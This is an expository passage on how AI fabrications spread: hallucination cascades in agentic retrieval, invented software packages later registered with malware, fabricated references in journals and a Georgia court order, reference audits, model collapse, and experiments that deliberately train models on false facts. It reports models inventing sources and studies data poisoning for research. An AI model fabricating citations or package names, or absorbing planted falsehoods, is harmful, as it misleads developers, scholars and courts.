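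The same problem limits checks within a single answer. Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, studied systems that answer a question in five stages: they write a search query, retrieve documents, reason about them, use tools and compose the answer. Each stage works from the previous one's output, much as the colleagues' assistants work from one another's documents. Mishra calls an error a cascading hallucination if it meets four conditions:

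1. One stage produces a factual error.
2. The next stage receives the error as valid input.
3. The next stage's output is consistent with that input but false.
4. The error stays at least as large from stage to stage.

The third condition explains why ordinary checks miss these errors. A checker that compares each stage only with the one before it will find nothing wrong, because every step after the initial error follows logically.

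Mishra's detection system, CHARM, also looks further back. It gives each stage three scores from 0 to 1. One is high if the retrieved evidence doesn't support the output, another if the meaning has drifted from earlier stages, and a third if the model's confidence has risen unexpectedly. CHARM combines them as follows:

p = 0.4 × evidence + 0.4 × drift + 0.2 × confidence

CHARM stops the process if p reaches 0.55. For instance, scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 give a p of 0.60, which is enough. CHARM can then search again, return to an earlier stage, consult a different model or ask a person. However, even the highest possible evidence score contributes only 0.4, so an error that affects only one score never triggers a stop.

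Mishra planted errors in 1,500 runs of a system based on GPT-4o. CHARM detected 89.4 percent of the errors within one stage and reduced wrong final answers by 82.1 percent. When the model reviewed its own answer, it caught 12.8 percent of the errors. A method that checked only final answers detected 24.3 percent, but this comparison is hard to interpret because such a method can't detect an early error within one stage. CHARM also raised false alarms in 5.3 percent of clean runs. The paper gives the number of clean runs as 500, but the sets it lists add up to 600.

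Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so Mishra also ran CHARM on 50 wrong answers that had arisen without interference. It flagged 38, and a manual check found that 34 of these were cascades. The result is promising, but the sample is very small.

CHARM's main weakness for shared documents is that it relies on the retrieved evidence. It compares later stages with both the top search result and a summary of the top three, to guard against one false document. This helps if the other two results are independent. But in the company's folder, the top three could be the proposal, the email and the wiki page, and CHARM would then count one fabrication three times, as a colleague might.

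### Invented software packages

Researchers can measure part of this process precisely by studying software packages, which are ready-made code that programmers can install with one command from a public registry. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. These are easier to identify than made-up surveys because anyone can check whether a registry lists a package, while there is no complete list of surveys to search.

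Spracklen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models and found that commercial models invented an average of 5.2 percent of the packages they named, while open models invented 21.7 percent. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same programming questions to five newer models. They invented between 3.6 and 5.0 percent, and the one open model among them was not an outlier. The models did not search the package registries. Searching them could have prevented many of these errors.

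Invented names also recurred, both within and across models. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned invented packages 1,098 times but used only 605 different names. All five models produced the same 104 of the study's 2,282 invented names, and those 104, less than 5 percent of the total, account for about 42 percent of the mentions. In the earlier study, by contrast, 81 percent of the invented names were each produced by only one model.

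This makes a second opinion less useful than it appears. If two developers use assistants from different companies and both assistants recommend the same package, the models may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages. Churilov suggests that this happens when tutorials refer to a package by an informal name, which several models then reproduce as its real name. Counting each model as an independent source would be the same error as counting each document in the company's folder as one.

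*Importing Phantoms* (2025) distinguishes between natural hallucinations, in which a model comes up with a nonexistent package by itself, and induced ones, in which the prompt already names it. Copying can turn the first kind into the second. For example, a developer might paste a model's installation command for a nonexistent package into a project's setup instructions. A colleague's assistant that later reads those instructions can repeat the error just by accepting the name.

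Most models seem likely to accept an invented package name. In an example from *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user on a deadline asked for help with a nonexistent package, and 16 of 17 models went along with the request. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, sample code, a list of options and a security tip. In another example, the model with the lowest hallucination rate in the study attributed an invented package to Microsoft, which would make a developer less likely to check it. These are single prompts, and the name came from a user's message, so they don't give a rate for setup instructions. Churilov's study doesn't give one either, because it measured what models write, not what people copy. Each step is plausible, but how often invented names spread this way is unknown.

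The registry check can also fail because anyone can register an unused name and attach harmful code to it. Churilov found that about 1 percent of the invented names had been registered within six months, at least one of them with malware. Researchers may have registered some of the others to keep them from attackers. Either way, a developer who looks up one of these names will find a real package, so the name the model invented will seem legitimate.

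## Invented references in papers and court filings

Invented references, like invented software packages, are easier to identify than invented statistics because scholars and lawyers list the works they rely on. But once enough people have cited the same nonexistent work, a search for it can make it seem real.

In citation laundering, an invented or unsupported claim gains credibility because later documents cite it or cite each other. The process could begin when a researcher writing about computer security asks a model for a source on how many small firms have no backup policy.

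1. The model invents a paper called "Backup Practices in Small Firms", with plausible authors, a real journal and a year.
2. The researcher publishes an article that lists this paper among its references.
3. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, reads the list and creates an entry for the paper, although it has no document to link to.
4. Other authors copy the reference from the article, or from an assistant that found it there.
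5. Someone who wants to check the reference searches for it, finds an entry with several citations and concludes that the paper exists.

*Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes Google Scholar's entries for invented references, which are marked "CITATION". Many real works have entries like this too, such as old books that aren't online, so the mark alone isn't a reason for suspicion.

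### How authors come to publish them

In July 2026 the journal PNAS retracted a commentary about the aging brain that had been in print for nine months. According to the journal's notice, as Li and Mei (2026) report in *Whose Fault Is It?*, the editors had noticed references they couldn't verify. The authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed IDs, the numbers that identify papers in a large database of medical research, into formatted references, and hadn't checked the result. Most of the dozen or more references could not be found in public databases. The journal also objected to a figure the authors had made with AI.

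The authors apparently started with the numbers of real papers, so they had little reason to expect invented references. A model that doesn't look up the numbers can only guess which papers they refer to, and its guesses will be perfectly formatted. Ordinary reference software would have retrieved the actual records. Other authors ask AI to find the sources, as one did for a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that the journal later retracted.

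Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, told Lin (2026) in an interview for *Is AI Creating a Crisis in Biomedical Research?* that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary. He knew that chatbots invent references and checked them all, but after several rounds of revision the journal's editor questioned one that the chatbot had added.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten commercial models and found no formal citations in 3,030 replies to prompts that didn't ask for any. It therefore attributes all the fabrications it found to the request to cite. But a draft that already has a reference list may prompt citations much as a request does, even if the user only wants better wording.

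Editors make the same mistake. In November 2026 Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial about academic freedom written by the editors of one of its education journals, who couldn't explain its fake references, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026). That month the US National Academies also had to delay a report on how journals should retract flawed papers, because *Science* had found apparently fabricated sources in it (Belizovsky, *The US Academies*, 2026).

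### An audit of 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before peer review.

The software first searched for each title in two large catalogs of academic work and found 95.1 percent of them. A small OpenAI model then removed references to sources such as news articles and cleaned up titles the software had misread, and a second search reduced the unmatched share to 1.54 percent. Finally, the researchers looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

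Titles that were still missing weren't necessarily inventions. Some references contain errors, and some real works are in no catalog. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't try to decide which individual references were fake. They estimated how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before chatbots became common. In simplified form:

invented references ≈ (u − u₀) × N

Here u is the unmatched share in a given month, u₀ is the share expected from the earlier years, and N is the number of references that month. In PubMed Central, the difference between u and u₀ reached 0.27 percent by August 2025. At about 3 million references a month, that is roughly 8,100 invented references, close to the published estimate in the table.

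| Collection | Unmatched share above the earlier level, August 2025 | Estimated invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones, so a small group of authors producing worthless papers can't account for the increase.

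The estimate assumes that ordinary errors stayed as common as before. If authors had simply begun to cite more obscure works, it would count those as invented too. The assumption is reasonable because the unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose more in fields whose papers showed more signs of AI writing, with a moderate correlation of 0.44.

The method also misses some invented references because it checks only titles, and a model can attach the wrong authors to a real title. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, found a reference with a real title and the correct conference in which every author was wrong.

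Zhao and colleagues' method can also miss invented references. In the last step, they accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that several papers had cited it. This rule makes sense for old books, but it also excludes an invented paper from the count once enough papers have cited it.

### Why a second audit found far fewer

Topaz and colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covered 2,471,758 papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, from January 2023 to February 18, 2026. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), they found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about 4 invented references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026.

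Some reports have mistaken the last figure for the share of papers affected, which is lower because a paper can contain several invented references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives that share in its title, equivalent to about 36 per 10,000.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Three preprint servers and a 10 percent sample of PubMed Central | Open-access part of PubMed Central |
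| Period | 2020 to 2025 | January 2023 to February 2026 |
| References checked | All that appear to be academic | Only those with a PubMed ID |
| What they counted | Rise in untraceable titles above the earlier level | Individual references they judged to be invented |
| Result | 146,932 in 2025 | 4,046 in the whole period |

The two totals cover different collections and periods, but the gap remains when the comparison is limited to PubMed Central. Topaz and colleagues found 56.9 invented references per 10,000 papers and checked about 39 references per paper, which works out to about one invented reference in 6,900. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27 percent for August 2025, or one in 370, almost 19 times the rate Topaz and colleagues found.

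The main reason is probably that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed ID, which excluded 23 percent of the 125.6 million references, according to HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026). A paper that doesn't exist has no ID of its own, so the excluded references probably include most of the invented ones. An invented reference could still pass the filter if it carried another paper's ID. The model may have made up the ID, or, as a reader suggested in a comment on Retraction Watch's article, the publisher's software may have attached the closest match.

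Some of the 4,046 references may also have been wrongly flagged. Topaz told Lin that the system was 91 percent accurate. If this means that 91 percent of the references it flagged were invented, the true number is about 3,700. According to Practical Neurology, the validation did not estimate how many invented references the system missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked considerable detail about its methods.

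The Lancet figure is therefore best read as a minimum. The larger estimate is probably closer to the real number, but it depends more on assumptions.

Both audits found the steepest increase from mid-2024. Topaz attributes the timing partly to the 100 to 200 days that medical journals take to publish a paper. This can't be the whole explanation, because preprint servers have no such delay and the increase there began at about the same time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants had by then started searching the web and compiling reference lists for their users.

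Smaller audits had similar results. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports that almost 300 papers from three major conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025 each contained at least one invented reference. Half of those papers were from the most recent conference. At the main conference covered by *Testing Our Foundations*, the number of confirmed invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

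The newest models may already be reversing the trend. Stanford researchers gave 20 models the prompts that earlier papers had used to show known weaknesses, and found that the latest models hardly ever invent references (Gubailovsky, *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More*). The audits can't confirm this, because one ends in August 2025 and the other in February 2026, and many of the papers in them date from months earlier. People also keep using older models, and Topaz told Retraction Watch that the contamination "does not go away when the AI gets better".

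### How often an invented reference is cited again

An invented reference that appears in a single paper does limited damage. It comes to look legitimate only if other authors repeat it, and there is much less evidence about how often they do.

The clearest case is a nonexistent work with 43 citations in Google Scholar, which Tay discusses. Its supposed authors are real and have published on roughly the same topic, so the reference would look plausible even to someone who knew the field. Tay also points out that such references existed before language models. Authors have long copied references from one another without reading the works.

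Authors may have copied the 43 citations from earlier papers, or several models may have invented the same reference, as they did with software packages. Only copying is laundering in the strict sense, but a reader who finds the entry can't tell which happened. Comparing the details of the citations could help, since copied references often share an odd page number or a misspelling.

Zhao and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. They counted references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar as references in other papers. The share of these references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections, so invented works are building up in the place where people would check them. The counts don't distinguish authors who copied a reference from those who received it from a model.

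The evidence from the Lancet audit is weaker than it first appears. In Columbia's statement, Topaz describes a paper with 18 invented references out of 30 and says that "some of those citations are already being cited by other papers". In the interview with Lin, however, Topaz says that the papers containing invented references continue to attract citations, which doesn't mean that other papers repeat the invented references. A surgeon might cite the paper for its own results without repeating any of its 18 invented references.

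An invented reference can also carry over from a preprint to the published version of the same paper. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimate that 85.3 percent of the invented references were still there, even though authors, reviewers and editors had had another chance to notice them.

### Invented authors with real records

Some invented works do exist as documents. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found in *The Ghost Couple* that when models make up experts, they tend to produce the same names and even the same pairs of names. Two common ones are Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, who have appeared as volcano experts, astronauts and co-authors of academic papers.

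404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* reports that the researchers found 1,655 records under such names on Zenodo, an online repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. The records have false publication dates and are attributed to journals that don't exist. But each has a real DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to papers, because anyone with a free Zenodo account can create one. The academic search engines Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar list papers under these names without verifying them.

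A reader who checks one of these papers will find a working identifier and a text to download. A search for the author may also bring up other mentions of the name. 404 Media reported on a company whose supposed founder was an Elena Vasquez, and the fact-checking site Snopes found that a false statement about a nurse had been attributed to an executive director of that name. A reader could mistake these results for one real person's career, although different people's models may have invented each of them separately.

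The records show how easily invented work can enter academic indexes. It is unclear whether researchers rely on it, because 404 Media gives no count of citations to the 1,655 records. The names can even help expose generated papers, at least while models keep generating them so often.

Invented terms can spread through papers in much the same way. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique, but the term appears in dozens of papers, according to Computing's *AI-enabled fakery has ‘infiltrated academic publishing’ say researchers*. Reviewers and editors evidently let it pass many times.

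Authors do repeat nonexistent things, but nobody has measured how often they repeat a given invented reference. Researchers could start with the 4,046 references from the Lancet audit, search for each title in later papers, and ask the authors who cited it where they found it.

### Correcting the record

At the time of the Lancet audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers and had corrected, retracted or otherwise responded to about 45. However, many of the papers were only a few months old, and journals are slow to deal with errors of all kinds. Retracting a flawed paper currently takes about three years, according to Belizovsky. The National Academies want journals to finish their inquiries within 25 weeks.

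Researchers also disagree about what publishers should do. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argued in a commentary in *The Lancet* that a paper with an invented reference should be retracted, because its authors are responsible for everything in it. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on how much the results rely on the reference. Topaz similarly considers a correction more proportionate when one or two invented references are incidental to the findings. In that audit, 91 percent of the affected papers had only one or two.

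Resnik's distinction makes sense for judging a paper but is less helpful for stopping laundering. An incidental reference is as easy to copy as a central one, and the next author may use it to support a main argument. A retraction doesn't reach authors who have already copied the reference, and the search engine may keep its entry. Topaz and colleagues recommend that indexes attach warnings to the records of affected papers, which would at least help people who find the paper through a search.

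Errors in review articles are a particular concern because medical guidelines often build on reviews. Topaz and colleagues found 16.7 invented references per 10,000 review articles, compared with 10.6 for other papers. Reviews have longer reference lists, which may explain part of the difference. Topaz told Lin that the team had not followed patients and couldn't say whether any had come to harm.

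### A court order based on invented cases

Courts in the United States decide cases largely by following earlier decisions, so lawyers may treat a judge's order as a source of law. An invented decision is therefore more serious in an order than in a lawyer's brief.

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case in Georgia, the wife asked the trial court to reopen the case because she had not been properly notified of it. The court refused, in an order that relied on two decisions that don't exist. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reports that the husband's lawyer drafted the order and the judge signed it. Reason (2025) notes that judges in many state courts commonly leave the drafting to lawyers.

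The wife appealed and pointed out in her brief that the two decisions were fictitious. The husband's lawyer responded by citing more fictitious decisions. Of the 15 cases the lawyer cited on appeal, 11 were invented, according to Mondaq's *Is generative AI a threat to the integrity of the justice system?*. On June 30, 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals canceled the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and penalized the lawyer (Watkins, *Shahid v. Esaam*, 2025).

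Like the owner's notes file, the judge's signature hid where the text came from, and it also gave the text more authority. The appeal exposed the error because the wife had a strong reason to look up every case the order cited. Readers of a scientific paper rarely have as strong a reason to check its references.

Courts have still not solved the problem. In June 2026 the same appeals court dealt with another lawyer-drafted order that contained an invention, and it called the practice "regrettable" (Berman, *Trial Court’s Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, 2026). Berman also refers to a case from earlier that year in which a litigant forfeited the argument that a court had relied on fictional cases. An objection therefore has to be timely as well as correct. In another Georgia case, a federal judge fined a lawyer $1,000 over an AI-written filing with bogus citations and ordered the lawyer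 to pay almost $6,500 toward the other side's costs.

These cases show how an invented decision can get from a draft into a court's order. They don't establish that other courts later cited it, which would be the legal equivalent of the 43 citations.

### What automated checks can catch

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of invented references get past arXiv's moderators, who are not expected to check reference lists. Topaz and colleagues want publishers to run automated checks before peer review. The *Science* journals already do so, according to Li and Mei, and the medical journals *NEJM* and *JAMA* also have tools for verifying references. The publisher PLOS is still considering its options.

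The main difficulty is false alarms, because invented references are rare. The share of flagged references that are really invented is:

precision = c × p ÷ (c × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of all references that are invented, c is the share of those that the check catches, and f is the share of real references that it flags by mistake. Suppose a check catches 95 percent of invented references and wrongly flags 1 percent of real ones. If p is 0.27 percent, the estimate for PubMed Central, the precision is about 20 percent, so about four out of five flagged references are real. If the false alarms are spread evenly, about a third of papers with 40 references, all of them real, would have at least one flagged.

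*Testing Our Foundations* started with 464 suspicious references from real papers and confirmed 30 as invented after checking them by hand. The researchers were cautious, so some of the others may have been invented too. Real sources, especially web pages, can also disappear. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that a significant share of web references in scholarly papers stop working over time.

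A classifier that uses only the text of a reference does worse than a database search. The one in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* learned, for example, that invented references tend to list fewer authors. When tested on references from a model that was not in its training data, it rated an invented reference as more likely to be fake than a real one about 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That may be good enough to decide which references to check first, but not to reject a paper.

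The same study found that agreement between models is a much better sign that a reference is real. When at least three models gave the same reference, accuracy rose from 16.5 to 95.6 percent. This works as long as the models make different mistakes. It would be less reliable for an invented reference that Google Scholar already lists, because several assistants could find the entry and all confirm it.

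False alarms do less harm if the publisher asks the author about a flagged reference instead of rejecting the paper. Taylor & Francis returns papers with doubtful references to their authors, and usually rejects a paper if more than a small proportion of its references are doubtful. An author who has read a source can send a link or a copy within minutes. Asking for the document also keeps an empty entry in Google Scholar from being taken as proof that the source exists. For the records on Zenodo, the publisher would also have to check that the journal exists.

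None of this helps when the cited paper is real but doesn't support the claim. Zhao and colleagues consider this problem more common than invented titles and harder to detect. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called invented references the "tip of the iceberg" in the interview with Retraction Watch. Tay explains that academic search assistants can largely avoid inventing references by citing only documents they have retrieved, but they can still misrepresent those documents. Software can compare a claim with the text of its source, though no current method is foolproof.

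The owner's next assistant might therefore cite a real article about security in small firms for the 62 percent figure. The title, authors and DOI would all be correct, so the citation would pass every check for invented references. To find the error, someone would have to open the article and look for the number.

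## What training on generated text does to later models

Training is the only way fabricated output can return to a model and change its parameters. If developers train a future model on web pages that repeat the 62 percent figure, the model could produce the figure in a session where nobody has pasted, saved or retrieved it.

Most research on training with generated text concerns model collapse, a broader problem in which models lose quality and variety as they learn from the output of earlier models. A remedy for collapse may do nothing about entrenchment, and vice versa, though the two are easy to confuse.

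### The original experiment

The term "model collapse" dates from a 2023 preprint. The later version, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), describes the process as a loop. A first model learns from human text and generates the training text for a second model, which generates the training text for a third, and so on. Rare material disappears first, in the stage called early collapse. In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original human text and often has much less variety.

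"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" identifies three sources of error. The main one is that a limited sample can miss rare items by chance. A model may also be too simple for the data, like a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks. Finally, the training procedure may fail to find the best fit even with unlimited data.

To test this on language, the researchers trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia text. They split the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, which produced a generated dataset of the same size for training the next model. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real text cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Later models trained only on generated text scored 20 to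 28 points worse. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original text in each round, performance got only slightly worse.

One prompt was about medieval church towers. The first model continued it with a muddled passage on architecture that described an 18th-century church as dating from the late 19th century. By the ninth generation, the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails.

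Later models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, which is consistent with the loss of variety. They also produced some text that the first model would never have generated, because they had learned errors that earlier models introduced. These learned errors are closer than the loss of variety to a fabrication returning through training.

### The simplest case

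A simple calculation shows why variety shrinks. Suppose a program fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to M numbers, draws M new numbers from the fitted curve, fits a curve to those, and repeats. If it uses maximum likelihood, it chooses the mean and variance that make the numbers most probable. The mean is their average, m, and the variance is:

s² = (1/M) × Σ(x − m)²

This tends to underestimate the true variance, σ², because m is the average of the same numbers and therefore lies closer to them than the true mean, μ, does. The following identity gives the size of the error:

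Σ(x − μ)² = Σ(x − m)² + M(m − μ)²

The left side averages Mσ². The last term averages σ², because the mean of M independent draws has a variance of σ²/M. That leaves (M − 1)σ² for the middle term, so the expected variance of the fitted curve is:

E[s²] = (1 − 1/M) × σ²

The next generation starts from the fitted curve and loses the same share again. After n generations:

E[s²ₙ] = (1 − 1/M)ⁿ × σ²

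With M = 100, the variance falls by an average of 1 percent per generation. After 100 generations, about 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰) remains on average. The median is only about 13 percent, because a few runs with unusually large variances pull up the average.

Dividing by M − 1 instead of M removes the average loss of variance, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still eventually shrinks to zero. Chance errors compound from one generation to the next, and nothing restores a narrowed curve to its original width. In the example, the median run would keep only about 36 percent of its variance after 100 generations.

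*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) reports that the time until a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. If a statement appears once in a set of 100, there is a 37 percent chance that it will be absent from the next set of 100, and once absent it can't return. Facts that appear only once, such as an obscure person's birthday, are therefore among the first to disappear. Models already tend to fabricate such facts, so collapse would probably lead to more fabrications, but not to any particular one.

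### Keeping the old data

In this loop, each generation's text replaces all earlier text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping the earlier text. They trained successive language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, either replacing the previous stories with newly generated ones or adding the new ones to all the earlier stories, including the original set. Replacing the stories raised the error for every model they tried, while adding to them kept it level or lowered it.

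They also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data:

error with replacement = c × n

error with accumulation = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ c × π²/6

Here n is the number of generations and c is the error of the first model, which sees only real data. The value of c is σ²d/(T − d − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of input variables and T is the number of data points added per generation. Under accumulation, the newest batch in generation i makes up only 1/i of the data, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much as it would if that batch were all the data, and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. The sum of the 1/i² factors never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

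The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's. It includes a third case in which the training set keeps growing but contains only newly generated data. The figures for that case are approximate.

| Generations | Replacement | Growing set of generated data only | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

In the third case, the error grows slowly but without limit, so a larger dataset alone doesn't prevent collapse. To prevent it, the dataset must retain the earlier data, including the original.

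*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the bound beyond linear regression. But in an experiment with images of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulation slowed the rise in error without stopping it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

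### Disagreement about the danger

Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some papers count any increase in error, others only an error that grows without limit, and others the loss of rare data. Two groups looked at the same graph, in which the error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. One group called this collapse, and the other took it as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

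Schaeffer and colleagues also consider the most alarming scenarios unrealistic, since developers don't delete existing internet data after training a model. They calculate that even in a simple version of the replacement loop, the time to total collapse grows with the amount of data, so with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. They expect average performance to hold up but some rare data to disappear. Two of them also worked on the accumulation study, so their view isn't an independent endorsement of it.

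Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, are more pessimistic. They argue that even 1 percent of synthetic (model-generated) data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. In their linear regression model, the extra error that remains when data are plentiful is approximately:

extra error ≈ p² × D

Here p is the synthetic share of the data, and D measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data differs from the real one. More data can't remove this error unless p or D also falls. If p is 1 percent, the extra error is only 0.0001 × D, but at 31 percent, the estimate for recent web text cited earlier, it would be almost 0.1 × D. The result is therefore much more worrying when poor synthetic data makes up a large share of the data than when it makes up a small one.

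The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that the error can stop growing, while Dohmatob and colleagues show that it may never fall to the level achievable with real data alone.

The last of the eight definitions, the appearance of hallucinated data, is the most relevant to fabrications. Schaeffer and colleagues don't forecast how common this will be. They note that the research on accumulation concerns average error and hasn't been connected to the other kinds of collapse. A model with a low average error can still give a false answer to a user who asks about a subject on which it learned something false.

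### Mixing and filtering

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) narrows the conditions for collapse. It returns to the repeated fitting of bell curves and proves that any fixed share of real data above zero prevents collapse. The share can even shrink toward zero, if it does so slowly enough. But with less real data, the estimate of the mean takes longer to approach the true value.

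Developers can also select which generated text to use. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset worked much better than unverified synthetic data, and sometimes better than the full set of human-written data. But according to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), an organization that checks synthetic data against its own narrow collection may discard the variety that later models need.

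Another option is to filter out generated text altogether. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) gives a formula for what an imperfect detector achieves:

a′ = a(1 − e₁) ÷ (a(1 − e₁) + (1 − a)e₂)

A detector used to filter out generated text wrongly rejects some human text and lets through some generated text. If 69 percent of the text is human-written, and the detector rejects 5 percent of that but lets through 10 percent of the generated text, filtering raises the human-written share to about 95 percent.

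That would help against collapse, but the detector checks whether text was generated, not whether it is true. It would discard accurate generated articles and keep a page where the owner of the IT company had typed the 62 percent figure by hand.

### Why a single false claim is different

Entrenchment concerns a particular false statement, so it can happen without collapse, which changes the shape of a whole distribution. A later model could have a rich vocabulary and reproduce many rare facts, yet still repeat the invented survey. Accumulating data might even help the survey last, because the old pages that mention it stay in the training set.

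The theory of collapse suggests how one invented answer could replace others. In the simplest loop, where each generation copies answers at random from the one before, only one answer eventually remains. Shumailov and colleagues show that each answer's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. If the first model gives "62 percent" with probability 0.12 and "58 percent" with probability 0.11, the two have almost the same chance of becoming the standard answer. Chance played a similar part in Druck and Smith's retrieval experiment.

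Agreement among the copies may also matter. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that models can have more trouble filtering out consistent misinformation than errors that differ from one another. If a thousand people all copy the owner's figure, a later model has a single wrong answer to learn, which it wouldn't have if each person published a different invented percentage. The finding comes from small models in a controlled setting, and the paper states that it isn't evidence about commercial ones.

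### How many copies a model needs

In several experiments, researchers have deliberately taught models false or fictional facts. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, further trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After 1,000 statements per false fact, the models preferred the false capital to the true one in 95.8 to 100 percent of direct tests.

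*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) added fictional facts to the pretraining of small models, which is closer to how a model would learn from the web. *Believe It or Not* (2025) used longer documents that presented a false fact as true and measured when models began to treat it as true.

| Experiment | Material about each false or fictional fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
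| Tian and Rizoiu, capitals | 1,000 short statements | False capital preferred in 95.8–100% of direct tests |
| *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* | Up to about 1,000 exposures | Rapid learning up to about 300, little gain after 1,000 |
| *Believe It or Not* | 2,000–10,000 documents of about 500 tokens | Models typically begin to treat the fact as true |

These numbers aren't thresholds for the web, because the experiments used different tests and some concentrated the false material in a short period of training. A real training set is much larger (15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3), and other text in it may contradict the claim or dilute it. *Rewriting History* (2025) found that adding documents about a fact makes a model more likely to learn the fact but doesn't guarantee that it will, and that removing them doesn't always stop the model from learning it. A single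 page on the owner's website would therefore be very unlikely to teach a later model the 62 percent figure, but a few hundred pages might, especially if little else had been written on the subject.

The wording of the copies matters too. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), repeating one sentence taught a model to recite a fact but not necessarily to use it in other contexts. Training for eight times as long didn't help, but more varied examples did. When assistants rewrite a fabrication for an email, a wiki page and an article, they may produce the kind of variety that helps a later model learn it.

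A model can also state a falsehood without relying on it much. In a game designed by Tian and Rizoiu, models answered seven yes-or-no questions about a country's capital, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight city cards. Training on a false capital raised the share of games that ended with that city by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points, although the trained models almost always preferred it when asked directly.

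### When the story outlasts the number

Tian and Rizoiu's second experiment used real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in the Australian state of New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during that season's bushfires. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related matters, but had charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires.

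The researchers trained a model on 100 passages from the posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text, then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. After training on the posts, the model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after the corrected versions and 1 after the neutral text. Most of these answers were responses to prompts that didn't mention arson.

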